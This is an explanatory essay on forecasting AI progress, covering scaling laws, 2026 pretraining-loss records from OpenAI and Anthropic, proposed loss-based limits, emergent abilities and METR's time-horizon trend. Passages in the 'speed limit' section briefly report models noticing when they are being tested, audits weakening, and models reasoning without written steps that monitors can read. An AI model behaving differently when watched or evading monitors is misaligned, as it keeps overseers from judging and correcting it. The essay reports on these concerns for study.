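The two teams disagreed about how to use additional compute. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan's team recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much data, whereas Hoffmann's team recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. Chinchilla supported the second recommendation by outperforming Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times as many parameters and about the same training compute. Hoffmann's team attributed the discrepancy to a training setting that Kaplan's team had not adjusted to the length of each run. Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song argued in 2024 that much of the discrepancy came from how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team had left out those that represent the vocabulary, which are a large share of a small model, and this changed the exponents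 of its scaling law.

*Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from one of Hoffmann's published charts and showed that the coefficients above fitted it poorly. The stated margins of error were also too narrow to be credible. Margins that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. The new fit gave *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, *a* = 0.35 and *b* = 0.37. The table compares the losses that the two sets of coefficients predict.

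| Model | Hoffmann's coefficients | Besiroglu's coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times the parameters and data | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Unlimited parameters and data | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The predictions are close for Chinchilla but diverge as models grow. Even with the right type of curve, small fitting errors grow when the curve is extrapolated.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used this curve to accurately predict the model's final loss on the company's own code. Few other AI forecasts have been accurate when extrapolated so far.

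### Why a power law, and under what conditions

Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan (2020) proposed one of several explanations for the power law. They picture the data as points on a smooth *d*-dimensional surface. A model with *N* parameters can divide this surface into roughly *N* patches and fit a simple function on each. The width of a patch is proportional to *N*^(−1/*d*). If the function is linear, its error grows with the square of the width. The excess loss depends on the square of the error, so it grows with the fourth power of the width. The excess loss therefore falls as *N*^(−4/*d*). On this account, an exponent of 0.35 would imply a surface of between 11 and 12 dimensions.

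In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Eric Michaud and colleagues suppose that a model learns separate skills in order of how often each one helps to predict text. If the usefulness of the *k*-th skill is proportional to *k*^−(1 + *a*), then a model that has learned *n* skills has an excess loss proportional to *n*^−*a*. The model's average loss can fall smoothly even if it acquires each skill abruptly and makes sudden gains on particular tasks, because most single skills lower the average only slightly.

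Since both theories predict a power law, we can't tell from a good fit which is right. But both attribute the power law partly to the data, one to its number of dimensions and the other to how often it requires each skill. If either is right, developers may change the power law when they change the data.

The formula assumes a fixed architecture, training method and distribution of training data, and it describes loss on one kind of test text. Within those limits, researchers can intervene on model size while holding the data constant, or the reverse, and check that the loss responds as predicted. This is the invariance Woodward requires of a causal generalisation, so the relation between loss and compute deserves to be called a law, though a local one, since a new curve must be fitted when the training recipe changes.

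Training recipes change a great deal over time. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public methods and datasets from each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better methods by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 44. Patel and Han compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss, because loss would unfairly favor models trained on text that resembles the test text. Their largest training run used only 10¹⁹ calculations, which is tiny by current standards, and they warn that better data may matter less for large models.

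### Loss over calendar time

Forecasting loss by date requires predicting how fast compute will grow and how fast recipes will improve, and the scaling formula contains neither rate. Suppose compute quadruples every year, the recipe stays the same, and developers divide each budget optimally between model size and data. With Besiroglu's coefficients, the part of the loss above the floor would shrink by about 22% a year. The absolute improvement would get smaller each year because the 22% would apply to a smaller remainder.

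OpenAI's record has the opposite shape. In November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of its models going back to GPT-3.5, released in 2022, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, fitted two connected straight lines to the results. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The record covers 13 models, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code, and the fit leaves out one unreleased model.

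Changing the scale does not remove the bend. In perplexity, the later decline is still about six times as steep as the earlier one, and it would look even steeper measured against the loss remaining above the floor. The exact ratio is uncertain. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on both companies' figures, gives a range of roughly 4 to 10.

The cause of the bend is less clear. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, much of the steep stretch reflects a backlog, and the decline should slow once OpenAI has worked through it. gw offers this as the default explanation that others must beat, not as an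 established fact.

It fits the long flat stretch in loss before 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. Alternatively, something lasting may have changed, such as AI systems now speeding up the research. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks a burst of AI-assisted breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027.

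The backlog and the lasting speed-up both explain the same points, but they imply very different future losses. OpenAI's latest unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026. At the recent rate, the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months, early in 2027. At the earlier rate, it would take 17 months. Two or three more models from 2027 would help to decide between the two explanations, but further analysis of the existing 13 probably won't.

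The measurement could also have produced part of the bend. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact. One criticism is that recent models have trained more heavily on code, so a test on code would exaggerate their general progress. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges that the test sample is small.

Mowshowitz also mentions a possible change of tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one with about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o used one with about 200,000. A larger vocabulary usually divides the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the switch would have raised the later losses and hidden some of the improvement after GPT-4, making the early stretch look flatter than it was.

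Anthropic's record of loss for its models since Claude 1 provides a partial check. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 research and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published it on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), a post replying to Pachocki. According to 机器之心, loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. An unreleased model from November 2026 had a loss of 0.225.

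机器之心 describes a clear steepening in Anthropic's loss trend in 2026, though a smaller one than OpenAI's. Loss fell by about 0.018 a year between Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then at an annual rate of about 0.043, or 2.4 times as fast, between Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and the unreleased model in November. METR's sevenfold figure for OpenAI excludes OpenAI's unreleased model. Excluding Anthropic's as well, so that its line ends at Fable 5.2, would make its increase even smaller. These are rough calculations from endpoints, but they suggest that the sharp steepening is more specific to OpenAI than typical of AI in general.

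Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of more compute from that of better recipes. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and co-author of the 2020 paper, said that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, and often far fewer. As 机器之心 points out, laws in California and New York use that number to define frontier models. Such thresholds work only while a given amount of compute produces roughly the same capability, and better recipes have kept changing that relationship.

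### What a given loss says about ability

We can expect loss to track ability because many kinds of knowledge help predict text. A model that can do arithmetic will assign a higher probability to the correct total on an invoice, and one that understands a program will better predict its next line. Pachocki argues that pretraining supplies the intelligence and that most other techniques only harness it. Lorica notes that falling loss has accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity.

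Loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are routine. A model could improve greatly at the few steps a proof depends on while its loss hardly changes. It could also lower its loss by learning the formatting habits of a particular codebase, which would be of little use elsewhere.

Researchers can predict both loss and task scores under controlled conditions. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that, at a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, a simple power law described the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks. Predicting accuracy directly from the training budget worked better than predicting loss first and then accuracy from loss, because the errors of the two steps compounded. This is a practical example of Reynolds's warning about chains of inferences.

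Pachocki makes a bolder forecast about future models. In a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at losses between 0.68 and 0.70 on OpenAI's test, but does not know what they will be. Pachocki also expects the main methods of auditing models to work less well, and models to recognise more often that they are being tested or trained.

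The range includes 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, where perplexity is exactly 2, but nothing in the mathematics makes that value a threshold for new abilities. The forecast rests on recent experience, in which models with lower losses have been more capable. It would be hard to prove wrong because almost any impressive new ability could count as a success. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which losses. A forecaster could test the relation by naming several abilities in advance, with a loss for each.

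Kaplan accepts that loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it does not reflect the effects of RL, which comes later. The table gives figures reported by 机器之心. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
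| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

From GPT-4o to o3, loss stayed almost constant while the capability score rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. This is probably because OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with RL to reason at length before answering. Across the three Claude models, the score rose by 10.5 points with no visible change in loss. These examples refute the claim that loss alone shows how capable a finished model is, but not the claim that lower loss makes a model stronger when post-training stays the same.

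Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much capability rises over time without any improvement in loss. The study covers 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, with release dates from January 2025 to July 2026 and between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the losses of the underlying pretrained models on text newer than any of their training data, and then fitted a linear formula:

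ECI score = *c*₀ + *c*₁ × loss + *c*₂ × release date

The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. Its last coefficient, *c*₂, is the yearly gain at constant loss, estimated at 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same era, so roughly half of their progress (6.9/13.3 = 52%, interval 35% to 75%) would have occurred without any fall in loss.

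Results on code, web pages and a miscellaneous collection were similar. This weakens the objection that OpenAI's use of code distorts its curve, though the results do not come from OpenAI's sample or its models.

In Ivanov's formula, the release date stands for everything other than loss that changed over 18 months, including post-training and how much computation a model uses to answer. The mix of these factors may change. Between GPT-4o and o3, which were released less than a year apart and had nearly the same loss, the capability score rose about three times as fast as in Ivanov's open-weight sample, although the two studies used different versions of the index. A powerful new kind of post-training can evidently raise scores much faster than the average rate. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

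### Loss as a speed limit

These questions have become practical because Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based partly on loss. Companies would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough, for instance by finding a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. According to 机器之心's summary of the case for using loss, it reflects a broad range of abilities in one number and does not saturate as benchmarks do. It may also give warning of abilities that nobody has tested for, and developers can measure it before starting RL, which has its own risks.

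A limit on pretraining loss would change the conditions that produced the past relation between loss and ability. A limit of 0.88 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan expects that developers under a limit would put more effort into RL, perhaps starting from smaller pretrained models. Ivanov's 52% comes from a period when developers were free to improve both stages. If that figure also held for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the pace of progress, and the slowdown would be smaller if developers shifted effort to post-training. Ivanov adds that halving the pace could still be worthwhile.

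Developers could also raise their models' measured loss on purpose. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter, so a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Kaplan describes more realistic methods, such as altering the last phase of pretraining or testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format. Customers do not pay for low pretraining loss, so a developer would lose almost nothing by making it look worse. It would lose more by lowering a capability score, since it would have to either sell a weaker product or lie about it. Davidmanheim thinks loss would be harder to game than most other plausible measures, but agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be easy.

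Anthropic has some preliminary evidence that strong pretraining may be safer than heavy RL. It post-trained four Claude models at about the same time and rated their misbehaviour in automated audits, where lower scores are better. 机器之心 reports that the scores fell as model size increased, from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, which might account for some of its good behaviour. Kaplan also concedes that OpenAI found models with lower losses can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which gives monitors less to read.

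Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores taken after RL, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI accelerates AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check unreleased models. This plan fits the evidence better than a limit on loss alone, because a capability gain from post-training would show up in at least one of the measurements.

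### Tokenisers and private test sets

The latest OpenAI and Anthropic models have losses of 0.732 and 0.225, but these figures are not directly comparable, partly because the companies use different tokenisers. Suppose that two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 240. If one model's tokeniser divides the passage into 300 tokens and the other's divides it into 400, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.60. The second model looks better only because its tokens are shorter. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a common limit on loss per token would make Anthropic appear closer to it.

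The remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes, which does not depend on the tokeniser:

loss per byte = loss per token × (number of tokens / number of bytes)

When loss is measured per byte, both models in the example have a loss of 0.20. OpenAI employees replied to the criticism by saying that this adjustment would be easy, and Ivanov's study already uses a measure that does not depend on the tokeniser. Loss per byte would also correct for any change of tokeniser within OpenAI's own record.

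Measuring loss per byte would not make results on different texts comparable, because some text is easier to predict. For example, a file full of standard programming phrases has a lower loss per byte than a page of poetry. OpenAI tested its models on private code that Anthropic doesn't have, so no change of units can make the two companies' results comparable. A company's private code may also resemble the code its models trained on, which would give those models an advantage over a rival's. Loss per byte also would not detect contamination or reflect anything a model learned through RL.

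A fair comparison would require an outside organisation to run every company's pretrained models on the same fresh text, ideally of several kinds. The text would have to stay secret, since a developer could otherwise train on it to lower the loss or, if there were a limit on how low the loss could be, find ways to raise it. The text would also become less useful as models trained on newer material that discussed or copied it. The evaluators would eventually need a new collection, and would have to run some models on both collections to make the results comparable.

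## Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Pretraining loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, but scores on particular tasks often improve unevenly. On some tasks, small models and models ten times as large do no better than guessing, but a still larger model does well. Anyone who extrapolated from the smaller models' scores would have missed the improvement. Researchers disagree about whether such jumps come from sudden changes in the models or from how people score the tests.

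### Flat lines that turn upwards

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and said that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models. The paper gave dozens of examples from published results in which scores stayed near chance as training compute grew, then rose sharply.

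One example was arithmetic with two- or three-digit numbers. Scores for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 family of models, stayed near zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at about 2 × 10²² calculations, in the 13-billion-parameter version. Scores for LaMDA, a Google family, jumped at about 10²³. Another example was MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on 57 subjects. Models trained with about 10²² calculations or fewer scored no better than the 25% expected from guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did substantially better.

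Flat results had already misled researchers. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suspected the architecture was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance without the changes they had suggested, using about eight times as much compute.

The size at which an ability appears also depends on how developers train the model. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA models at least twice its size had not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason.

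### How smooth progress can produce a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric can create these jumps. They begin with the usual scaling result, that a model's loss per token falls smoothly as the model grows. The probability of getting a single token right is *e* raised to the power of minus the loss, so it rises smoothly too. But researchers usually count a sum as correct only if every digit is right. If an answer has *L* tokens, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, then

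exact-match score ≈ *p*^*L*.

The table applies this formula to answers of ten tokens.

| Accuracy per token | Expected wrong tokens per answer | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Per-token accuracy rises by less than a quarter from the first row to the last, while the exact-match score rises more than eightfold. Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model that gets half of all tokens right will get about one ten-token answer in a thousand fully right, so on a test of 100 questions it will very likely score zero, the same as a model that has learned nothing.

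Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this account by having GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. On longer answers, exact-match scores jumped as model size increased. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. On that metric, the models improved steadily with size. With many more test questions, even the smallest models had exact-match scores above chance, and scores fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

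They next examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many contributors. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed signs of sudden jumps. More than 92% of the jumps in a hand-labelled list occurred under two metrics. One was exact match, and the other scores a model 1 if its most probable option is correct and 0 otherwise. The 92% is less striking if most of the tasks used those two metrics anyway.

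The clearest demonstration used image models, in which the researchers knew of no reported jumps. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they scored the networks by how many images had an error below a fixed cutoff, certain cutoffs made the score rise sharply at a particular network size. A similar jump appeared when a model had to classify several handwritten characters in a row correctly.

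These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created every published jump. The three researchers acknowledge this, and also that errors on different tokens are not independent.

### Jumps on smooth metrics

Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation a year earlier. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that LaMDA's loss on the correct answers improved while its scores stayed at chance, which fits the explanation. But on three tasks with written answers, the jump remained under every available metric, including ones that give partial credit. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo later showed by simulation that two common partial-credit metrics, BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum, also change sharply with small changes in the error rate, which weakens the evidence from those three tasks.

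Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, which plots scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same text and tested them throughout training on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, regardless of size. Scores on eight datasets improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exams, and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then gradually climbed.

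Du's team still found the turning point on the two exams when they switched to a smooth metric, the probability that the model gave to the correct option. So a sharp metric cannot be the whole explanation. But the curve bends at that point without jumping, and the value of 2.2 applies only to models with the same training text and tokeniser.

Du and colleagues also disputed some of the earlier evidence. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had shown that LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the truth (lower is better). Suppose the correct answers to four-option questions are spread evenly over A, B, C and D. A model that is always certain of A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives each option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75. Neither has learned anything about the questions, so a smooth fall from 1.5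 to 0.75 is not progress at the task. Du and colleagues suspect that only the largest LaMDA model beat the guessing baseline on the four tasks in question. If so, the smooth curves hid the fact that progress at these tasks appeared only in the largest model.

Chance in training can also produce jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed between runs of the same size. The seed sets a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. The models were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit ones. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but a plot of one run per size could show either smooth improvement or a sudden jump, depending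 on the seed.

Developers can rarely afford to train a frontier model more than once. Suppose the chance of learning some skill is 20%, 50% and 80% at three successive sizes. With one run at each size, the probability of two failures and then a success is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 32%. That result would look like a threshold at the largest size, even though the chance of learning the skill rose steadily.

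Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset part of it at random 80 times and retrained it each time on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored near zero because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, one group of runs still scored near zero while the other scored 25% or more. Above 20%, every run scored around chance or better. The runs also formed two groups when measured by loss, a smooth metric. Much of the sudden improvement on MMLU may therefore come from learning to answer with a letter, which is a different property from knowing law or history.

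The small addition models also showed one genuinely abrupt change. No run succeeded at the smallest sizes, but a group of runs succeeded as soon as the models reached three layers. Most runs did not succeed until the models were considerably larger.

Sudden changes also occur inside models during training. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next again. Induction heads form quickly, early in training, and the model's ability to use earlier text improves sharply at the same time. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports discontinuous changes in small models, using continuous measurements. Both findings concern changes within a training run, so they do not prove that abilities jump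 from one model size to the next, but they fit Michaud's theory that models learn individual skills abruptly.

### Which metric is gerrymandered?

The cutoff for reconstructed images is clearly gerrymandered, because the researchers chose it to create a jump. Exact match is harder to classify. Its scores stay flat at first because one wrong token makes a ten-token answer count as wrong, so a run of zeros gives little reason to expect the next model to fail. But users often need the whole answer to be right. A bank account number with one wrong digit out of ten is useless, even though its per-digit accuracy is 0.90.

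Smooth metrics can also mislead. As a model gets better at predicting text, it may assign a higher probability to the correct option without getting better at choosing it, because the wrong options become more probable too. On three multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the loss on correct and incorrect options fell together in small models and diverged only at the scale where accuracy rose. The rising probability of the correct options would have suggested progress on these tasks before accuracy improved.

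*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears suddenly on a binary metric but gradually on a finer one. Wei's definition requires that smaller models lack the ability and that their performance can't be used to predict it in larger models, so the answer depends on which condition matters. Small models may be unable to produce correct ten-digit answers, which meets the first condition, but their accuracy per digit makes the later success predictable, which violates the second. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reads the mirage argument as a claim about predictability that leaves researchers free to use sharp metrics.

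A forecast can therefore predict exact-match scores by extending the trend in the loss on correct answers. The fact that every model so far has scored zero doesn't show that the next one will too, because those zeros are consistent with either a permanent inability or steady progress that the test is too small to detect.

### Converting a smooth forecast into a score

A forecaster combines the two metrics by measuring how well small models predict the tokens of correct answers, extending that trend, and converting the result into an exact-match score. In the invented example below, each tenfold increase in compute halves the loss per token, and answers have ten tokens. The exact-match score is *e* raised to the power of minus ten times the loss.

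| Relative compute | Loss per token | Accuracy per token | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

On a test of 50 questions, the two smallest models would typically get none or one right, so their scores would look flat. But if loss keeps halving at the same rate, their losses already imply a score of 0.37 for a model with 100 times the compute of the larger of the two.

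The power law that Krajewski and colleagues fitted directly to benchmark scores has the same form:

−ln *Q* = *A*/*C*^*a*

*Q* is accuracy, *C* is training compute, and *A* and *a* are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. For exact match, the left side is the loss per token times the length of the answer, so the formula follows if that loss falls toward zero as a power law in compute. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescaled accuracy so that guessing scored zero. They used smaller runs to predict the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute, and the average error across 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on mathematical word problems.

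The study excluded runs that scored less than five points above chance, because those results were too noisy. The method can therefore predict how a score will grow after it rises above chance, but it has not been shown to predict when that rise will happen.

The conversion from loss to score can fail for several reasons, one of which is that some questions are easier than others. Suppose a model's accuracy per token is 0.99 on half the questions and 0.81 on the rest. The average is 0.90, which the formula converts to an exact-match score of 0.35. But the model will get 90% of the first group and 12% of the second exactly right, for a true score of 0.51. Forecasters can avoid this error by converting each question's accuracy separately before averaging.

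The order of averaging matters for other smooth metrics too. Krajewski and colleagues note that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average log pass rate on programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. This average of logarithms does not determine the average pass rate. If a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 10%, its average pass rate is 50%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 30%.

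Multiple-choice tests cause a different problem, because the result also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if the other three have 0.2 each, but wrongly if one of them has 0.5. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) measured the effect in five model families on 12 benchmarks. For about 90% of one set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute. That share fell to 40% for the probability of the correct answer relative to the other options, and switching to accuracy reduced the correlations further.

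The Brier score did not restore the lost predictability, so smooth metrics are not always predictable. Changes in the probabilities of wrong options also do not cancel out over many questions, because a shift from one wrong option to another matters only if one of them can compete with the correct answer. A forecaster would need to predict the probability of every option on every question. Schaeffer and Schoelkopf's team found some regularity in how probability was spread over the wrong options, but for a given probability of the correct answer, the probabilities of wrong options could still vary by several orders of magnitude.

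The conversion also fails if the smooth trend itself bends, as Du's team found it did at a loss of 2.2, or if training runs split into successes and failures. When runs split this way, Zhao and colleagues recommend predicting both the chance that a run succeeds and the score of a successful run.

How often these problems matter depends on the tasks and the training recipe. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found a smooth, predictable relation between pretraining loss and score on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to interpret.

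Small changes in method could alter the result. Scores on a common-sense test rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another, which offered more answer choices. Changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which of two training datasets looked better. Lourie and colleagues used results from only two projects, and they think better methods may make scores more predictable.

The 39% from Lourie's team is compatible with Krajewski's small errors because the two teams tested different things. Krajewski's team kept the architecture, data mixture and ratio of data to parameters fixed, fitted a separate curve to each benchmark, and extrapolated less than one order of magnitude. Lourie's team asked whether one simple type of curve would fit many tasks and still hold when the setup changed. A developer who plans to scale up a tested recipe can expect accuracy closer to Krajewski's.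 Outsiders predicting another company's next model usually lack that company's small-scale results and do not know which parts of the recipe will change.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tries to forecast task scores without assuming a fixed formula, partly because the curves take so many shapes. It still calls extrapolating these curves a challenge, even with carefully constructed metrics.

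## METR's time horizon

A test score is hard to extrapolate because it cannot exceed 100% and may jump merely because of how researchers count correct answers. METR tries to avoid both problems by expressing a model's results as a length of human working time. It fits a curve to the results that relates the model's chance of success to how long a task takes a human expert. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

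METR introduced the measure in March 2025, and the trend line in its chart of horizons against release dates has become one of the best known in AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the underlying test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

### From timed tasks to a trend line

METR starts with a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Time Horizon 1.1, the version it released in January 2026, has 228 tasks from three sources. SWAA supplies 66 very short tasks, most of which take a person a few seconds. HCAST supplies 157 longer ones, and RE-Bench supplies five research problems in machine learning. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that marks the result as pass or fail.

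METR then pays people to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. They are skilled professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person one hour and another person four counts as a two-hour task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate instead, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

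Each AI model attempts every task several times. METR fits a logistic curve to the model's passes and fails:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half. Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon:

80% horizon = *h*(1/4)^(1/*β*)

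For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an illustrative *β* of 0.6, the 80% horizon is 12 × 0.099, or about 1.2 hours. The same curve predicts a 40% chance of success on a 24-hour task. If *β* were 1, the 80% horizon would be three hours, although the 50% horizon would still be 12.

A 50% chance of success at a given length is an average across tasks, and a model's chance on individual tasks of that length can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

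Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each record-setting model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. Equal distances on a logarithmic scale represent equal multiples, so a straight line means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. METR does not use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the exponential growth is an empirical finding, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, and is not guaranteed by the statistical model.

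### From seven months to four

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though they thought growth might have sped up in 2024. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. If the trend continued and also held for real software work, within five years AI systems would be able to automate many tasks that take a person a month.

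Later models' time horizons grew faster than the seven-month doubling trend. After METR released Time Horizon 1.1, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Other estimates of the recent doubling time are close to four months. Starting from a 12-hour horizon, three years of seven-month doublings would give about 420 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work, while four-month doublings would give about 6,100 hours, or three years of full-time work.

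In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, set a median forecast of 24 hours in case growth had sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative.

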